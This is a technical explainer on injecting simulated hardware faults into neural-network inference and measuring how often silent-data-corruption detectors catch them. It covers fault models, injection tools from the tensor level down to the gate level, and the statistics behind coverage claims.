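# Fault injection into neural-network inference: measuring how many hardware faults a detector catches

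## Hardware faults, silent data corruption and what a detector should catch

Fault injection tests how a computer behaves when its hardware malfunctions. Engineers deliberately corrupt a value or a signal and observe the output. With neural networks, they mostly do this during inference, when a trained network computes an answer from a new input, such as a camera frame or a sentence. Inference is a long series of multiplications and additions, and chips occasionally compute one incorrectly. Some of these errors crash the program. Others only produce a wrong number, which later calculations use as usual, and the network returns a wrong answer that looks normal. Engineers call this outcome silent data corruption (SDC).

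Several kinds of detector aim to flag silent data corruption. A range check raises an alarm when an internal value leaves the bounds recorded in healthy runs. Other detectors repeat the computation, verify a checksum, or compare the network's internal activity with a learned model of normal activity. To test a detector, its designers inject thousands of faults and report the share of harmful ones that it flagged. That share is measured on the injected faults, and it is harder to say how well it applies to a chip in a car or a data centre. That depends first of all on what the designers counted as a fault and what they counted as harm.

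### From a fault to a wrong answer

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the usual terms: fault, error and failure. A fault is the cause, such as a flipped memory bit or a broken wire. An error is the incorrect state that the fault produces inside the machine, which in a neural network means a corrupted value. A failure happens only when the incorrect state reaches the output and the user receives a wrong result.

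Hardware faults often don't affect a program's output. A fault can lie dormant, as when a wire that always reads 0 is supposed to carry a 0. A corrupted value also has no effect if the program overwrites it before reading it, or never reads it.

Some operations in a neural network can also remove a corrupted value before it affects the output. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights (parameters fixed in training) and passes on the results, called activations. Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which replaces every negative activation with zero, so a corruption that leaves a negative number negative disappears. Max-pooling layers keep the largest activation in each small neighbourhood and discard the rest, including any corrupted ones. Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*,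 simulated faults in the image classifier AlexNet and found that ReLU and pooling stopped about 84% of them, on average, before the last layer. Only a small fraction of the faults that reached the last layer changed the final ranking of answers. But in one of their examples, a single soft error makes a network classify a truck as a bird, and a car that relied on the network might not brake.

How long a fault lasts also depends on whether it hits a weight or an activation. A neuron fault corrupts one activation during a single inference, while a weight fault corrupts a stored parameter that every later inference uses until someone reloads the model. Checking the weights only at loading time would miss faults that occur afterward. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) reports that electromagnetic pulses applied to this small inference accelerator could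 also corrupt a model that was already loaded and idle.

### How long a fault lasts

A soft error is a one-time bit flip that leaves the hardware undamaged. It happens when a high-energy particle, such as a neutron or an alpha particle, strikes the chip. If the flipped bit is in a temporary value such as an activation, repeating the computation gives the right result. If it is in a stored weight, the repeat uses the same bad weight, and the corruption lasts until someone reloads the model.

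A permanent fault comes from a manufacturing defect or from wear, and it can corrupt every computation that passes through the damaged circuit. Engineers usually simulate it with a stuck-at fault, in which one signal line always reads 0 or always reads 1. This is a simplification, since real defects can also join two lines or make one slow, but commercial simulators support it.

Intermittent faults appear and disappear. Gizopoulos, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Data Corruptions in Computing Systems*, trace recent reports of them to marginal defects, weak spots in the silicon that cause faults only at certain temperatures or voltages, or under certain workloads. These defects are hard to find. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), a study of defective graphics processors (GPUs) in ByteDance's training clusters, describes devices that pass general stress tests and then fail on particular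 training data, often because of ageing.

The names vary between authors. Meta (2025), for example, in an account of hardware reliability in its data centres, uses "transient" for faults that depend on load or heat, which are intermittent in the sense given here. (Meta also puts silent corruptions at roughly one fault per thousand devices, far above the rate it gives for cosmic rays.)

Whether a detector catches a fault can depend on how long the fault lasts. Suppose a chip runs each inference twice and compares the answers. A soft error in an activation will almost certainly affect only one of the two runs, so the answers will differ if the error changed the result. But a permanent fault, or a soft error that flipped a bit in a stored weight before the first run, may corrupt both runs in exactly the same way, in which case the answers will match and the fault will go undetected.

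### One injection, step by step

An experiment starts from a fault model, a stated assumption about which values the fault corrupts, how, how often and for how long. The simplest common choice is a single flipped bit in a single value. A single injection then goes like this:

1. The experimenter runs the network on an input with no fault and stores the output. This is the fault-free run, which many papers call the golden run.
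2. A random draw picks a target, say the 30th bit of one activation in the fourth layer.
3. The network runs again on the same input. At the chosen moment an injection tool flips the bit, and the computation carries on with the corrupted value.
4. The experimenter compares the new output with the stored one and puts the result into an outcome class.
5. Separately, the experimenter records whether the detector raised an alarm.

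Then the whole thing starts over with a different target or input, typically thousands of times.

In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulate stuck-at faults in a data-centre GPU and give unusually explicit rules for classifying the outcomes. If the faulty run takes more than twice as long as the fault-free run, they record a hang. If the hardware raises an exception, they record a detected unrecoverable error (DUE). Otherwise, they compare the contents of memory after the two runs and record a masked fault if they are identical or silent data corruption if they differ.

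The hardware can also detect a fault and repair it. Memories often carry an error-correcting code, which is extra bits stored alongside the data. Gizopoulos and colleagues describe the common version, which can correct one flipped bit in each 64 and detect two. Two flipped bits in the same 64 are therefore an example of a DUE, because the hardware can detect the error but can't recover the correct data.

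Hangs and DUEs delay the system, which may be dangerous in a moving car, but the system can at least detect them and respond. Detector studies concentrate on SDC because the inference finishes and the software receives a wrong result in the usual format, with nothing to indicate the error.

Despite the rules above, the same bit flip can count as SDC in one study and as masked in another, which changes a detector's score. Tung and colleagues count any wrong bit in the output memory, which makes sense for the short arithmetic test programs they ran. Li and colleagues argue that a bit-by-bit comparison would mislead for a classifier, whose output is a ranked list of labels with confidence scores. They mainly check whether the top label differs from that of the fault-free run. They also try checking whether the new top label falls outside the fault-free top five, or whether the confidence score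 moves by more than 10% or 20%. The choice of criterion made little difference for three of their four networks, but a large one for ConvNet, which has only ten possible labels.

### Why some bit flips matter and others do not

The position of the flipped bit has an enormous effect, and one worked example is enough to show why. A 32-bit floating-point number consists of 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. For ordinary numbers the value is

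(−1)^sign × 1.mantissa × 2^(exponent − 127).

To represent 0.5, the exponent field holds 126, or 01111110 in binary, and the mantissa bits are all 0. This gives 1.0 × 2^−1.

Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 changes the exponent field to 11111110, which is 254, and the value to 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit instead gives 0.5 × (1 + 2^−23), which differs from 0.5 by about 6 × 10^−8.

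Suppose the next layer multiplies the activation by a weight of 0.01 and adds the product to a few hundred others of ordinary size. After the exponent flip, the product is about 1.7 × 10^36. A 32-bit number carries only about seven significant decimal digits, so rounding discards all the other products, and the sum no longer depends on anything else in the image. If several sums in that layer use the same activation, the same happens to each, and the final ranking is likely to change. After the mantissa flip, the sum is off by about 6 × 10^−10, which could change the answer only if the two leading labels were practically tied.

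When Li and colleagues injected faults into floating-point numbers, only flips in the high-order exponent bits were likely to cause SDC, and flips from 0 to 1 were more dangerous than flips from 1 to 0. They attribute the asymmetry to correct values in a network clustering around zero. Any number smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in its top exponent bit, and flipping that bit makes the number huge, infinite or not a number (NaN), unless it was zero or extremely close to it. An exact zero, which ReLU often produces, becomes only 2.0. A flip from 1 to 0 in the same bit turns 4.0 into roughly 10^−38, which is effectively zero, and many correct activations are close to zero anyway.

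Many small accelerators use fixed-point formats, which have no exponent, but the high-order bits still affect the value most. *RAPID-DNN* (2026), a study of inference on small devices, attributes severe accuracy losses to faults in higher-order and sign bits.

### Correct means the same as without the fault

An injection experiment compares the network's output with that of a fault-free run, not with the correct answer. If a network misses a pedestrian on a dark street, and misses the pedestrian again after the experimenter flips a bit and reruns it, the fault is classed as "masked" because it didn't change the result. A detector that raises no alarm has behaved correctly, even though the network missed the pedestrian both times.

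This comparison is a sensible way to isolate the hardware's effect. A hardware-fault detector should not be judged on the network's own mistakes, which belong to a different kind of test. The comparison also works on unlabelled images.

If a bit flip makes the network see a pedestrian that it would otherwise miss, a criterion like that of Li and colleagues still counts the result as silent data corruption (SDC), because the answer differs from the fault-free one. According to *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026), a study of bit flips in language models, Chai and colleagues avoid this by counting only inferences that are correct without a fault and become incorrect with one. Both conventions are defensible, but they produce SDC rates, and therefore detection rates, that are not directly comparable.

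### Recall, precision and false alarms

The table below groups injections by outcome and by whether the detector fired. The counts are invented and cover 1,000 injected faults after which the inference finished normally, so they exclude hangs and DUEs.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful fault (causes SDC) | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless fault (masked) | 95 | 855 | 950 |

Recall is the share of SDC-causing faults that the detector flags, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. Precision is the share of alarms that come from SDC-causing faults, here 45 out of 140, or about 32%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless faults that set off an alarm, here 95 out of 950, or 10%.

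A detector can therefore have excellent recall even though two out of three of its alarms are for faults that would have had no effect. These alarms are a minor problem if the system responds by repeating the inference, but a serious one if it stops a car on a motorway. An alarm about a masked permanent fault is arguably useful, since the same defect may well cause harm on the next input.

Authors use these terms differently, and "precision" needs particular care. Li and colleagues define it as 1 minus the ratio of flagged harmless faults to all injected faults. On the invented counts above, their formula gives 90.5%, while the usual one gives 32%. Most injected faults are harmless, so dividing by all injected faults makes the share of false alarms look small. They define recall in the usual way.

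The table also omits the most common situation in service, an inference with no fault. Real faults are rare, so a detector that raised a false alarm on one fault-free inference in a thousand would produce far more false alarms than real ones. A careful evaluation therefore also has to count alarms on fault-free runs.

Safety engineers ask for a different quantity, diagnostic coverage. Schneider Electric's *diagnostic coverage* entry, which follows the industrial standard IEC 61508, defines it as the fraction of dangerous failures that automatic diagnostics detect. For road vehicles, Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* glossary defines it as the proportion of a hardware element's failure rate that its safety mechanisms detect or control. Recall normally gives every harmful injected fault the same weight, whereas diagnostic coverage weights each dangerous failure by how often it occurs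 in real hardware. Suppose a detector catches nearly every exponent flip but misses most faults in a chip's control circuits. An experiment that injects only bit flips in activations will give it high recall, even though its diagnostic coverage could be poor.

Avižienis and colleagues had already distinguished, in general terms, two ways a protective mechanism can fall short. It can miss faults of the kind its designers assumed, or the faults that occur in operation can differ from the ones they assumed. Fault injection measures how often the mechanism misses the assumed faults, but because the experimenter chooses which faults to inject, it cannot by itself measure how well they match the faults that occur in the hardware.

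## Injection tools, from tensors in software to gates in a simulated chip

An injection tool can corrupt only the values that appear in its description of the machine. The most abstract description is the network as its programmer wrote it, a series of operations on tensors (arrays of numbers, such as a layer's weights or activations). More detailed descriptions list the instructions that a processor executes, the chip's registers and the logic between them, or every logic gate. More detail lets the experimenter inject faults into more of the hardware, but each injection takes longer, often thousands of times longer. The level of detail also limits what a detection rate covers, since the rate can include only faults that the tool can represent.

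### Tensors: hooks, rewritten weights and a list of faults

PyTorch and TensorFlow are software frameworks for building and running neural networks. *PyTorchFI* (Mahmoud, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2020) describes a fault injector for PyTorch that uses hooks, which are functions that the user attaches to a layer and that PyTorch calls each time the layer has finished computing. The hook receives the layer's output tensor and overwrites the chosen element, and the next layer computes with the corrupted tensor. Mahmoud and colleagues also considered adding an extra layer after every convolution, but that would have meant rebuilding each network. Changing PyTorch's source code would have required separate patches for different processors and new versions.

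Injecting a fault into a weight doesn't require a hook, because weights exist before inference starts. The tool overwrites one element of the weight tensor and runs the network as usual.

Before the first injection, PyTorchFI runs one dummy inference to record the number of layers and the shape of their outputs, so that it can reject locations that don't exist. The user then specifies a layer, a channel (one of a convolutional layer's two-dimensional grids of activations) and a position in that grid, and chooses a random value, a zero or a single bit flip. Across 19 networks, the injection changed the running time by less than 10 milliseconds. *MRFI* (2023), which presents a later open-source injector, also describes PyTorchFI's added time as negligible. This small overhead let Mahmoud and colleagues run more than 107 million injections on six image classifiers with 8-bit activations, and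 slightly under 1% of the bit flips changed the top label.

PyTorchALFI extends this tool for large campaigns. It draws all the faults before the first inference and stores them in a matrix with one column per fault (Gräfe, Syed Sha and colleagues, 2023, *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models*). For a neuron fault, the rows give the image within its batch, the layer, the channel, up to three coordinates, and the bit to flip or the value to insert. The number of columns is the number of images times the passes through the dataset times the faults per image.

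The draw can give every layer a probability in proportion to its size,

F_i = (elements in layer i) / (elements in all layers).

A network might have 1,000 weights in its first layer and 99,000 in its second. If the injection tool is equally likely to pick either layer, half of the weight faults land in the first, although a particle striking the weight memory at random would hit the first layer only 1% of the time. The test would then overstate the share of faults caught by a detector that works better on the first layer than on the second.

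During the campaign, PyTorchALFI runs up to three models together on each image: the original, a copy with the next fault from the matrix, and a protected version with the same fault. For classifiers, it logs the top five labels, the fault's location, the value before and after corruption, and any infinite or undefined numbers. The user chooses whether a weight fault lasts for one image, one batch or a whole pass through the dataset. Because the matrix stays on disk, the user can later test a second detector on the same faults and images, so a difference in recall can't come from a different selection of faults.

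The TensorFlow tools replace operations instead. *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow* (Beyer, Morozov and colleagues, 2020) presents InjectTF, which copies the network's graph of operations and wraps every operation of the types the user lists, such as addition. Each wrapped operation corrupts one element of its result with a set probability. TensorFI, an earlier tool, also puts faults into chosen operators, though Mahmoud and colleagues point out that users have to modify their TensorFlow program to use it.

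For TensorFlow 2, Beyer and colleagues wrote InjectTF2, which works on whole layers. It runs the network up to the chosen layer once, stores that layer's outputs for the entire dataset, and starts every injection from there. This saves much time, but the stored outputs can take up 100 GB. Because it works on whole layers, InjectTF2 also can't separate faults in additions from faults in multiplications. With the older tool, which could, they had found that corrupted additions hurt a traffic-sign classifier more than corrupted multiplications did, although the network contains fewer additions. They suspect the cause is the network's activation function, in which an addition produces the final value.

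A tensor may also use a different number format from the chip. Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training*, deal with this by converting each value to an integer, flipping a bit, and converting back. With a scale of 0.01, an activation of 0.5 becomes the integer 50, or 00110010 in binary. Flipping the bit worth 64 gives 114, which converts back to 1.14. In 32-bit floating point, a flip could change the same activation to about 10^38, so faults are much easier to detect by looking for enormous values in the floating-point experiment. In their tests, the 32-bit sums and biases were more sensitive than the 8-bit values because they normally leave many high-order bits unused, and flipping one of those bits produces a disproportionately large number.

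A tensor-level tool can inject faults into stored weights and finished activations, but not into the partial sums inside a layer, the schedule that assigns work to the chip's arithmetic units, or the control logic that moves the data. Vinck and colleagues explicitly assume that the hardware protects this control logic.

### Bit flips and other perturbations of weights

Tensor-level tools can write any number into any position, including numbers that no plausible fault would put there. Gräfe and colleagues recommend bit flips for realistic simulation of hardware faults. A bit flip in a weight represents a soft error in the memory that holds the weight, if no error-correcting code corrects it. A bit flip in an activation represents a soft error in the register or buffer that holds the finished value.

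Replacing a value with a random one is less specific. It can approximate a control fault that lets an unpredictable value through, but the results then depend heavily on the range from which the value is drawn. By default, PyTorchFI draws a random number between −1 and 1. In most layers such a number would pass a range check, whether or not it changed the answer, while an exponent flip often produces a number that any range check would flag. The same detector could therefore score badly in an experiment that uses random values and very well in one that uses exponent flips.

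Setting an activation to zero in a tensor only partly matches what a hardware fault does. If a unit skips one multiplication, or its multiplier always outputs 0, one product is missing from a sum, but the whole activation rarely becomes zero.

No single fault in a digital chip adds small random noise to every weight. Such noise is more like the drift of analogue hardware, which stores weights as physical quantities such as conductance. Noise experiments can show how robust a network is, but the recall measured in them is weak evidence of how well a detector catches digital faults.

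### Instructions: corrupted registers in a running program

NVBitFI injects faults into programs on NVIDIA's graphics processors. According to the *NVBitFI* abstract, the tool adds its injection code to the compiled program while it runs, and only to the parts that the experiment targets. It needs no source code, so it can be used on the fast mathematical libraries that vendors often ship only in compiled form. To inject a fault, the tool picks a random instruction executed by one of the program's parallel threads, lets the instruction finish, and corrupts the register that received the result.

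LLTFI works at a slightly higher level, on the intermediate code that a compiler generates before machine instructions. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLTFI's injection code slows the program by 68% on average and by 117% at worst. This slowdown is still small by the standards of hardware simulation.

Instruction-level tools can inject faults into loop counters and memory addresses as well as the network's values, so the faults can also crash or hang the program. They can't inject faults into the hardware that distributes threads, or into registers that instructions don't refer to, such as those between the stages of an arithmetic unit.

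The missing scheduler is a serious problem for simulating permanent faults, because the assignment of operations to hardware determines which results a broken unit corrupts. Many accelerators (chips built for neural networks) multiply matrices on systolic arrays, which are grids of identical multiply-and-add units that pass operands to their neighbours at each clock tick. Omland, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *API-based Hardware Fault Simulation for DNN-Accelerators*, consider a program with ten matrix multiplications, each of which needs four of a chip's 16 arrays. There are 43,680 ways to assign one multiplication and about 10^46 ways to assign all ten. They suggest simulating a best and a worst case. Sadati, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *DLAFI*, instead model a systolic array's scheduler inside a compiler-based injector, which can then determine which operations run on the faulty unit.

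### Registers: simulating the chip clock tick by clock tick

Chip designers write a register-transfer level (RTL) description, which lists every register and the logic that computes its next value at each clock tick. A simulator runs this description before the chip exists. To inject a fault, the experimenter makes the simulator temporarily override one register bit. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) does this with "force" and "release", standard commands in the hardware language SystemVerilog.

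In principle, this reaches every register in the design, including the control registers. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026) cites a review of 139 papers that found the control part of accelerators understudied, and a second survey reporting that software-level injection misses some failures of execution flow.

Simulating hardware in this much detail is slow. *Thales* (2022) injected a flip into every register bit at every clock tick while a simulated accelerator computed one 7 × 7 convolutional layer, far smaller than those in practical networks. This took 2.629 billion injections and 216,000 CPU hours, or about 0.3 seconds per injection. Tonetto and colleagues simulated a complete chip running only the first layer of the image classifier ResNet-50. One pass took between 29 minutes and more than six hours, depending on the size of the array.

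### FIdelity: deriving tensor faults from the chip's structure

*FIdelity* (He, Balaprakash and Li, 2020) avoids most of this computation by working out in advance how a register fault changes a tensor. It covers transient flips in flip-flops, the one-bit cells that make up registers. For each kind of flip-flop, it calculates a reuse factor, the largest number of activations that a flip lasting one clock tick can corrupt. This factor depends on how many multipliers read the value and for how many ticks.

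They applied the method to NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source accelerator design. In their configuration, 16 groups of multipliers work in parallel, and each holds its weight for 16 ticks. The table shows the resulting fault models for a convolutional layer.

| Where the bit flips | Share of flip-flops | Effect on the layer's output |
|---|---|---|
| Input or weight, before the on-chip buffer | 7.3% | Every activation that uses the value |
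| Input, between the buffer and the multipliers or inside them | 16.2% | 16 activations at the same position in 16 neighbouring channels |
| Weight, in the same places | 21.6% | Up to 16 neighbouring activations in one row of one channel |
| Partial sum or output | 37.9% | One activation |
| Local control, such as a "result valid" signal | 5.7% | One activation, replaced by a random value |
| Global control, such as the layer's dimensions | 11.3% | Failure of the whole computation |

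A single flipped activation, the usual neuron fault in tensor-level tools, corresponds at best to the 37.9% in the fourth row.

To check the fault models, He and colleagues injected 60,000 faults into an RTL simulation of NVDLA, 10,000 in each of six layers from different networks. Of these, 10,028 corrupted the layer's output or made the simulation time out. They compared each of these cases by hand with the prediction for the same flip-flop and clock tick. In all 8,262 data path cases, the prediction matched both the corrupted activations and their wrong values exactly. In the 138 local control cases, it matched the corrupted activation but not the value, as expected, because the model substitutes a random value. The assumption that a global control fault always causes failure was somewhat too pessimistic, since about 9.5% of these faults did not change the final answer.

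This is strong evidence for single transient flips in the data path of one design. It doesn't cover permanent faults, and the comparison of individual cases left out the roughly 50,000 masked faults.

With these models they then ran 46 million injections in ordinary software, on four image networks and a translation network. To turn the results into a failure rate they used, in simplified notation,

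FIT = R × N × Σ_r w_r Σ_c s_c (1 − u_rc)(1 − m_rc).

R is the raw fault rate of one flip-flop and N is the number of flip-flops. The first sum runs over the network's layers, each weighted by its share w_r of the running time. The second runs over the kinds of flip-flop. For each kind, s_c is its share of all flip-flops, u_rc is the probability that a flip-flop of that kind is idle during the layer, and m_rc is the probability that the network masks the fault.

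The object detector YOLO had a failure rate of 9.5 FIT (failures per billion hours). He and colleagues estimate that these flip-flops may contribute at most 0.2 FIT if a self-driving car's chips are to meet the strictest automotive safety level. Even with perfect protection for all global control registers, the three image classifiers stayed above that limit. When a fault corrupted one activation in the 16-bit floating-point classifiers, the answer changed over 45% of the time if the activation moved by more than 100, and under 4% of the time if it moved by less.

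FIdelity ran more than 10,000 times faster than RTL simulation. He et al. estimated that obtaining a statistically meaningful failure rate from RTL simulation alone would take over 100 million CPU hours.

They also compared their results with plain single bit flips in software, which underestimated NVDLA's failure rate by a factor of up to 25. On a different accelerator, Tonetto and colleagues found that software flips overestimated the effect of faults, changing the top label 5.3 times as often, on average, as flips in the simulated hardware. The two results are compatible because the studies measure different things. He and colleagues count failures across the whole accelerator, including those from control faults and faults that corrupt many activations, which plain flips leave out. Tonetto and colleagues measure how often one fault inside the array changes the answer, and the array masks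 many faults before they reach an activation. A software-only estimate is therefore not a safe upper or lower bound.

### Hybrid simulation: hardware detail only where the fault strikes

A transient fault affects only a small part of one layer's computation, so there is little reason to simulate the rest in hardware detail. *A Fault Injection Framework for AI Hardware Accelerators* (2023) uses an early version of this idea, simulating one channel of a convolutional layer at RTL and running the rest of the network in software. This combination is over 100 times faster than the corresponding hardware simulation.

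Omland and colleagues build the fault into the software function that multiplies matrices. The function first computes the correct product C = A·B at full speed. If a fault has turned a small block B of one operand into B̃, the function corrects only the affected part of the output:

C̃ = C − A·B + A·B̃.

The experiments flipped one buffer bit in each of 24,800 ResNet-50 inferences per hardware configuration. A normal inference took 104 milliseconds on a desktop processor, and simulating the fault added at most 11%. This method is reportedly around 100,000 times faster than full hardware simulation, which would take days for one inference.

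ENFOR-SA, the tool that Tonetto and colleagues built, keeps a real RTL simulation in the loop:

1. PyTorch runs the network up to the target layer.
2. The tool cuts one small tile out of the layer's activations and one out of its weights, and sends both to a simulated systolic array.
3. The simulator multiplies the tiles tick by tick and flips one register bit on the way.
4. The tool writes the result back into the layer's output, and PyTorch finishes the inference.

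On ResNet-50's first layer, this was 569 times faster than simulating the full chip, averaged over five array sizes. The speed-up fell from 1,156 times on the smallest array to 199 times on the largest, because a larger array makes up more of the chip and leaves less of it to skip. Compared with injecting in software, this was only 6% slower on average.

This method can inject faults into some control signals that tensor tools can't reach. Each unit in the array has a "valid" bit, and if a fault clears it, the unit skips one multiplication. A second bit tells the unit to take over the running sum from the unit above. If a fault sets that bit during a computation, the error travels down the whole column, so faults near the top do more damage. But the simulation no longer includes the processor core, the on-chip memories or the circuits that fetch data, so it can't reproduce a fault that loads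 the wrong block of weights.

### Gates: every wire in the circuit

Design software translates the RTL description into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them. A one-line multiplication in RTL becomes hundreds or thousands of gates, and the experimenter can hold any of their wires at 0 or 1. HDFIT, an open-source tool that Tonetto and colleagues used for comparison, can inject faults into netlists as well as RTL. It adds fault code to every assignment in the circuit description, which is slow even at RTL, where HDFIT took about twice as long as ENFOR-SA on the same arrays.

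Simulating a netlist is slower still, so gate-level campaigns tend to use short programs or small circuits, though NVIDIA has run one on a GPU. *Towards Fault Simulation at Mixed Register-Transfer/Gate-Level Models*, which covers automotive processors rather than neural networks, reports that keeping only part of the design at gate level made fault simulation 3.5 to 8.4 times faster with no loss of accuracy. Stuck-at experiments on a netlist also leave out temperature and voltage, which many intermittent faults depend on.

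### One faulty multiplier at four levels

Suppose one unit in an 8 × 8 systolic array has a defective multiplier. A textbook multiplier has one AND gate for each pairing of a weight bit with an activation bit, and adders sum the gates' outputs, each scaled by a power of two. In the defective multiplier, the gate for bit 6 of the weight and bit 5 of the activation (counting from 0) always outputs 1.

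At gate level, the experimenter can describe the defect exactly. The gate's output is worth 2^(6+5) = 2,048, and the defect adds this amount whenever the gate should have output 0. So 3 × 5 gives 2,063 instead of 15, and 63 × 63 gives 6,017 instead of 3,969. But 70 × 40 still gives the correct answer, 2,800, because bit 6 of 70 and bit 5 of 40 are both 1, so the gate should output 1.

At RTL, the multiplier may be written as just a multiplication sign, so there is no gate to inject a fault into. The nearest substitute is to force bit 11 of the product's register to 1. For 3 × 5, this gives the same wrong answer, 2,063. For 63 × 63, it changes nothing because bit 11 of 3,969 is already 1, so the simulation records a masked fault where the real chip would make an error.

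An instruction-level tool can corrupt the result of one multiply instruction. To imitate a defective multiplier, it would have to corrupt every multiplication the hardware sends to that unit, but the program doesn't specify which ones those are. If the chip has instructions for whole matrices, the registers a program can access hold only the finished sums, not the individual products.

The usual tensor-level experiment flips one bit of one activation during one inference. With the real defect, if each unit keeps its own running sum, the faulty unit computes about one output in 64 in every layer that runs on the array, and many of those outputs would be too high by a multiple of 2,048 before scaling. A PyTorchFI user could program this pattern as a custom perturbation, but would first have to identify it by studying the fault at a lower level. A range check that catches a single exponent flip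 might miss this pattern, and recall from the usual experiment doesn't measure whether it does.

### Which tools are available

| Tool | Level | Fault types | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorchFI | Tensor | Bit flip, random value, zero or custom, in weights and activations | On the Python package index in May 2026 |
| PyTorchALFI | Tensor | Bit flip or random value, transient or lasting | Code published by Intel Labs, described in 2023 |
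| TensorFI | Tensor, by operator | Configurable faults in operator results | Public code; early version required Python 2 |
| InjectTF, InjectTF2 | Tensor, by operator or by layer | Bit flip; InjectTF also random value and zero | Public code for TensorFlow 1 and 2, described in 2020 |
| LLTFI | Instruction | Bit flips in intermediate code | Described in 2022; DLAFI (2025) adds permanent faults in systolic arrays |
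| NVBitFI | Instruction | Corrupted result registers | Public code from NVIDIA |
| FIdelity | RTL effects, injected in software | Transient flips in flip-flops | Method published in 2020 |
| HDFIT | RTL or gate | Faults in any assignment of the circuit description | Open source; Tonetto and colleagues ran it for their 2026 comparison |
| ENFOR-SA | RTL for one tile, software for the rest | Transient flips in a systolic array | Public code, 2026 |

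Publicly available injection tools may not be maintained. Users can still install PyTorchFI, according to its PyPI page, *PyTorchFI*, and its Libraries.io entry, *A runtime fault injection tool for PyTorch*, lists version 0.6.0, but Mahmoud and colleagues reported tests only with PyTorch 1.0 to 1.4. Framework updates can also make a tool unusable. Beyer and colleagues couldn't adapt InjectTF to TensorFlow 2 and had to redesign it completely. The first version of the redesigned tool, InjectTF2, accepted only networks whose layers form a single chain.

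## Turning injection counts into a coverage figure

Any percentage computed from the outcomes of an injection campaign is normally an estimate, because even a small network has millions of possible faults and almost all campaigns inject only a random sample of them. The image classifier ResNet-20 has 268,346 weights of 32 bits each. Each bit can be stuck at 0 or at 1, which makes 17,174,144 permanent faults in the weights alone. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, tried every one of them on 10,000 test images, which took about 37 days.

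### How many faults to inject

The usual formula for the sample size comes from Leveugle and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*:

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t² p(1 − p))).

- N is the number of possible faults, and n is the number to inject.
- e is the acceptable margin of error, so 0.01 means one percentage point either way.
- t depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%.
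- p is the expected share of faults that lead to the outcome of interest, such as silent data corruption (SDC). Nobody knows p in advance, so most experimenters set it to 0.5, which gives the largest n.

The formula comes from taking the usual margin of error for a percentage, t√(p(1 − p)/n), correcting it for sampling from a finite list, and solving for n. When N is very large, the correction becomes negligible and n is roughly t²p(1 − p)/e². For a 1% margin at 95% confidence with p = 0.5, this gives 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01², or about 9,600 injections.

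The number of injections needed hardly depends on the size of the network. At 99% confidence, Ruospo and colleagues calculate that ResNet-20 needs 16,625 injections and MobileNetV2, which has eight times as many possible faults, needs 16,639.

However, the margin is in percentage points, and one point is large when the rate is tiny. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger for Belle II* uses this method with p = 0.5. In its simulation of the full design, one of 5,908 runs passed (0.02%). The formula gives a margin of about 1.3 points for that many runs, dozens of times the measured rate. A margin calculated from the observed rate would be much narrower.

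### Recall has a smaller denominator

A sample of 9,600 is large enough to estimate the share of injections that cause SDC, but recall is calculated only over the faults that cause SDC, which are far fewer.

If 1.3% of injections cause SDC, the 9,600 injections yield about 125 harmful faults. That gives the SDC rate a margin of about 0.2 points. If the detector flags 112 of the 125 harmful faults, its recall is 90%, with a margin of about 5 points. Reducing that margin to one point would take about 3,460 harmful faults, or 266,000 injections. *Whose Fault Is It*, a paper on fault analysis for automotive chips, gives the same general advice to use a larger sample when a smaller share of faults develops into failures.

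Flagging 299 independent harmful faults without a miss supports a claim of more than 99% recall at 95% confidence. If a detector's true recall were 99%, the chance of it flagging n such faults in a row would be 0.99^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. At an SDC rate of 1.3%, producing 299 harmful faults takes about 23,000 injections on average. A campaign of exactly 23,000 has roughly an even chance of falling short, so it is safer to continue until 299 harmful faults have occurred.

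If the detector misses one harmful fault, the requirement rises to 473 harmful faults, which take about 36,000 injections to produce. Claiming more than 99.9% recall requires 2,995 harmful faults without a miss, or about 230,000 injections.

Injecting only into the top exponent bits, where most flips do harm, yields the 299 faults quickly, but the coverage claim then applies only to faults in those bits.

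### Stopping early, or carrying on

These numbers are valid only if the experimenter fixes the plan in advance. Suppose a detector misses one of the first 299 harmful faults, and the experimenter then extends the test to 473, the number required for a plan that allows one miss. This gives the detector two chances to pass. If its recall is exactly 99%, it passes about 7.6% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

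Choosing among several samples creates a similar problem. Sharma, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Statistical Random Fault (SRF) Sampling for efficient Functional Safety*, drew three random samples of 4,800 faults from one block of a neural processing unit. The detection rates were 74.6%, 73.5% and 74.78%. They used the lowest, which is cautious, since reporting the highest would have biased the result upwards.

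Sequential rules let an experimenter check the results after every injection without inflating the error rate. A simple rule keeps a running score that starts at 1. The experimenter multiplies the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, each time the detector flags a harmful fault, and by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1, each time it misses one.

If the true recall is exactly 99%, the expected next score equals the current one, which makes the score a martingale. If the recall is lower, the score falls on average. In both cases, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the experimenter checks. So the experimenter can stop as soon as the score reaches 20 and claim more than 99% recall at 95% confidence. This takes 332 harmful faults if the detector misses none, and each miss adds about 255 more. The 299-fault plan is the extreme version of this rule, in which the first miss permanently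 sets the score to zero.

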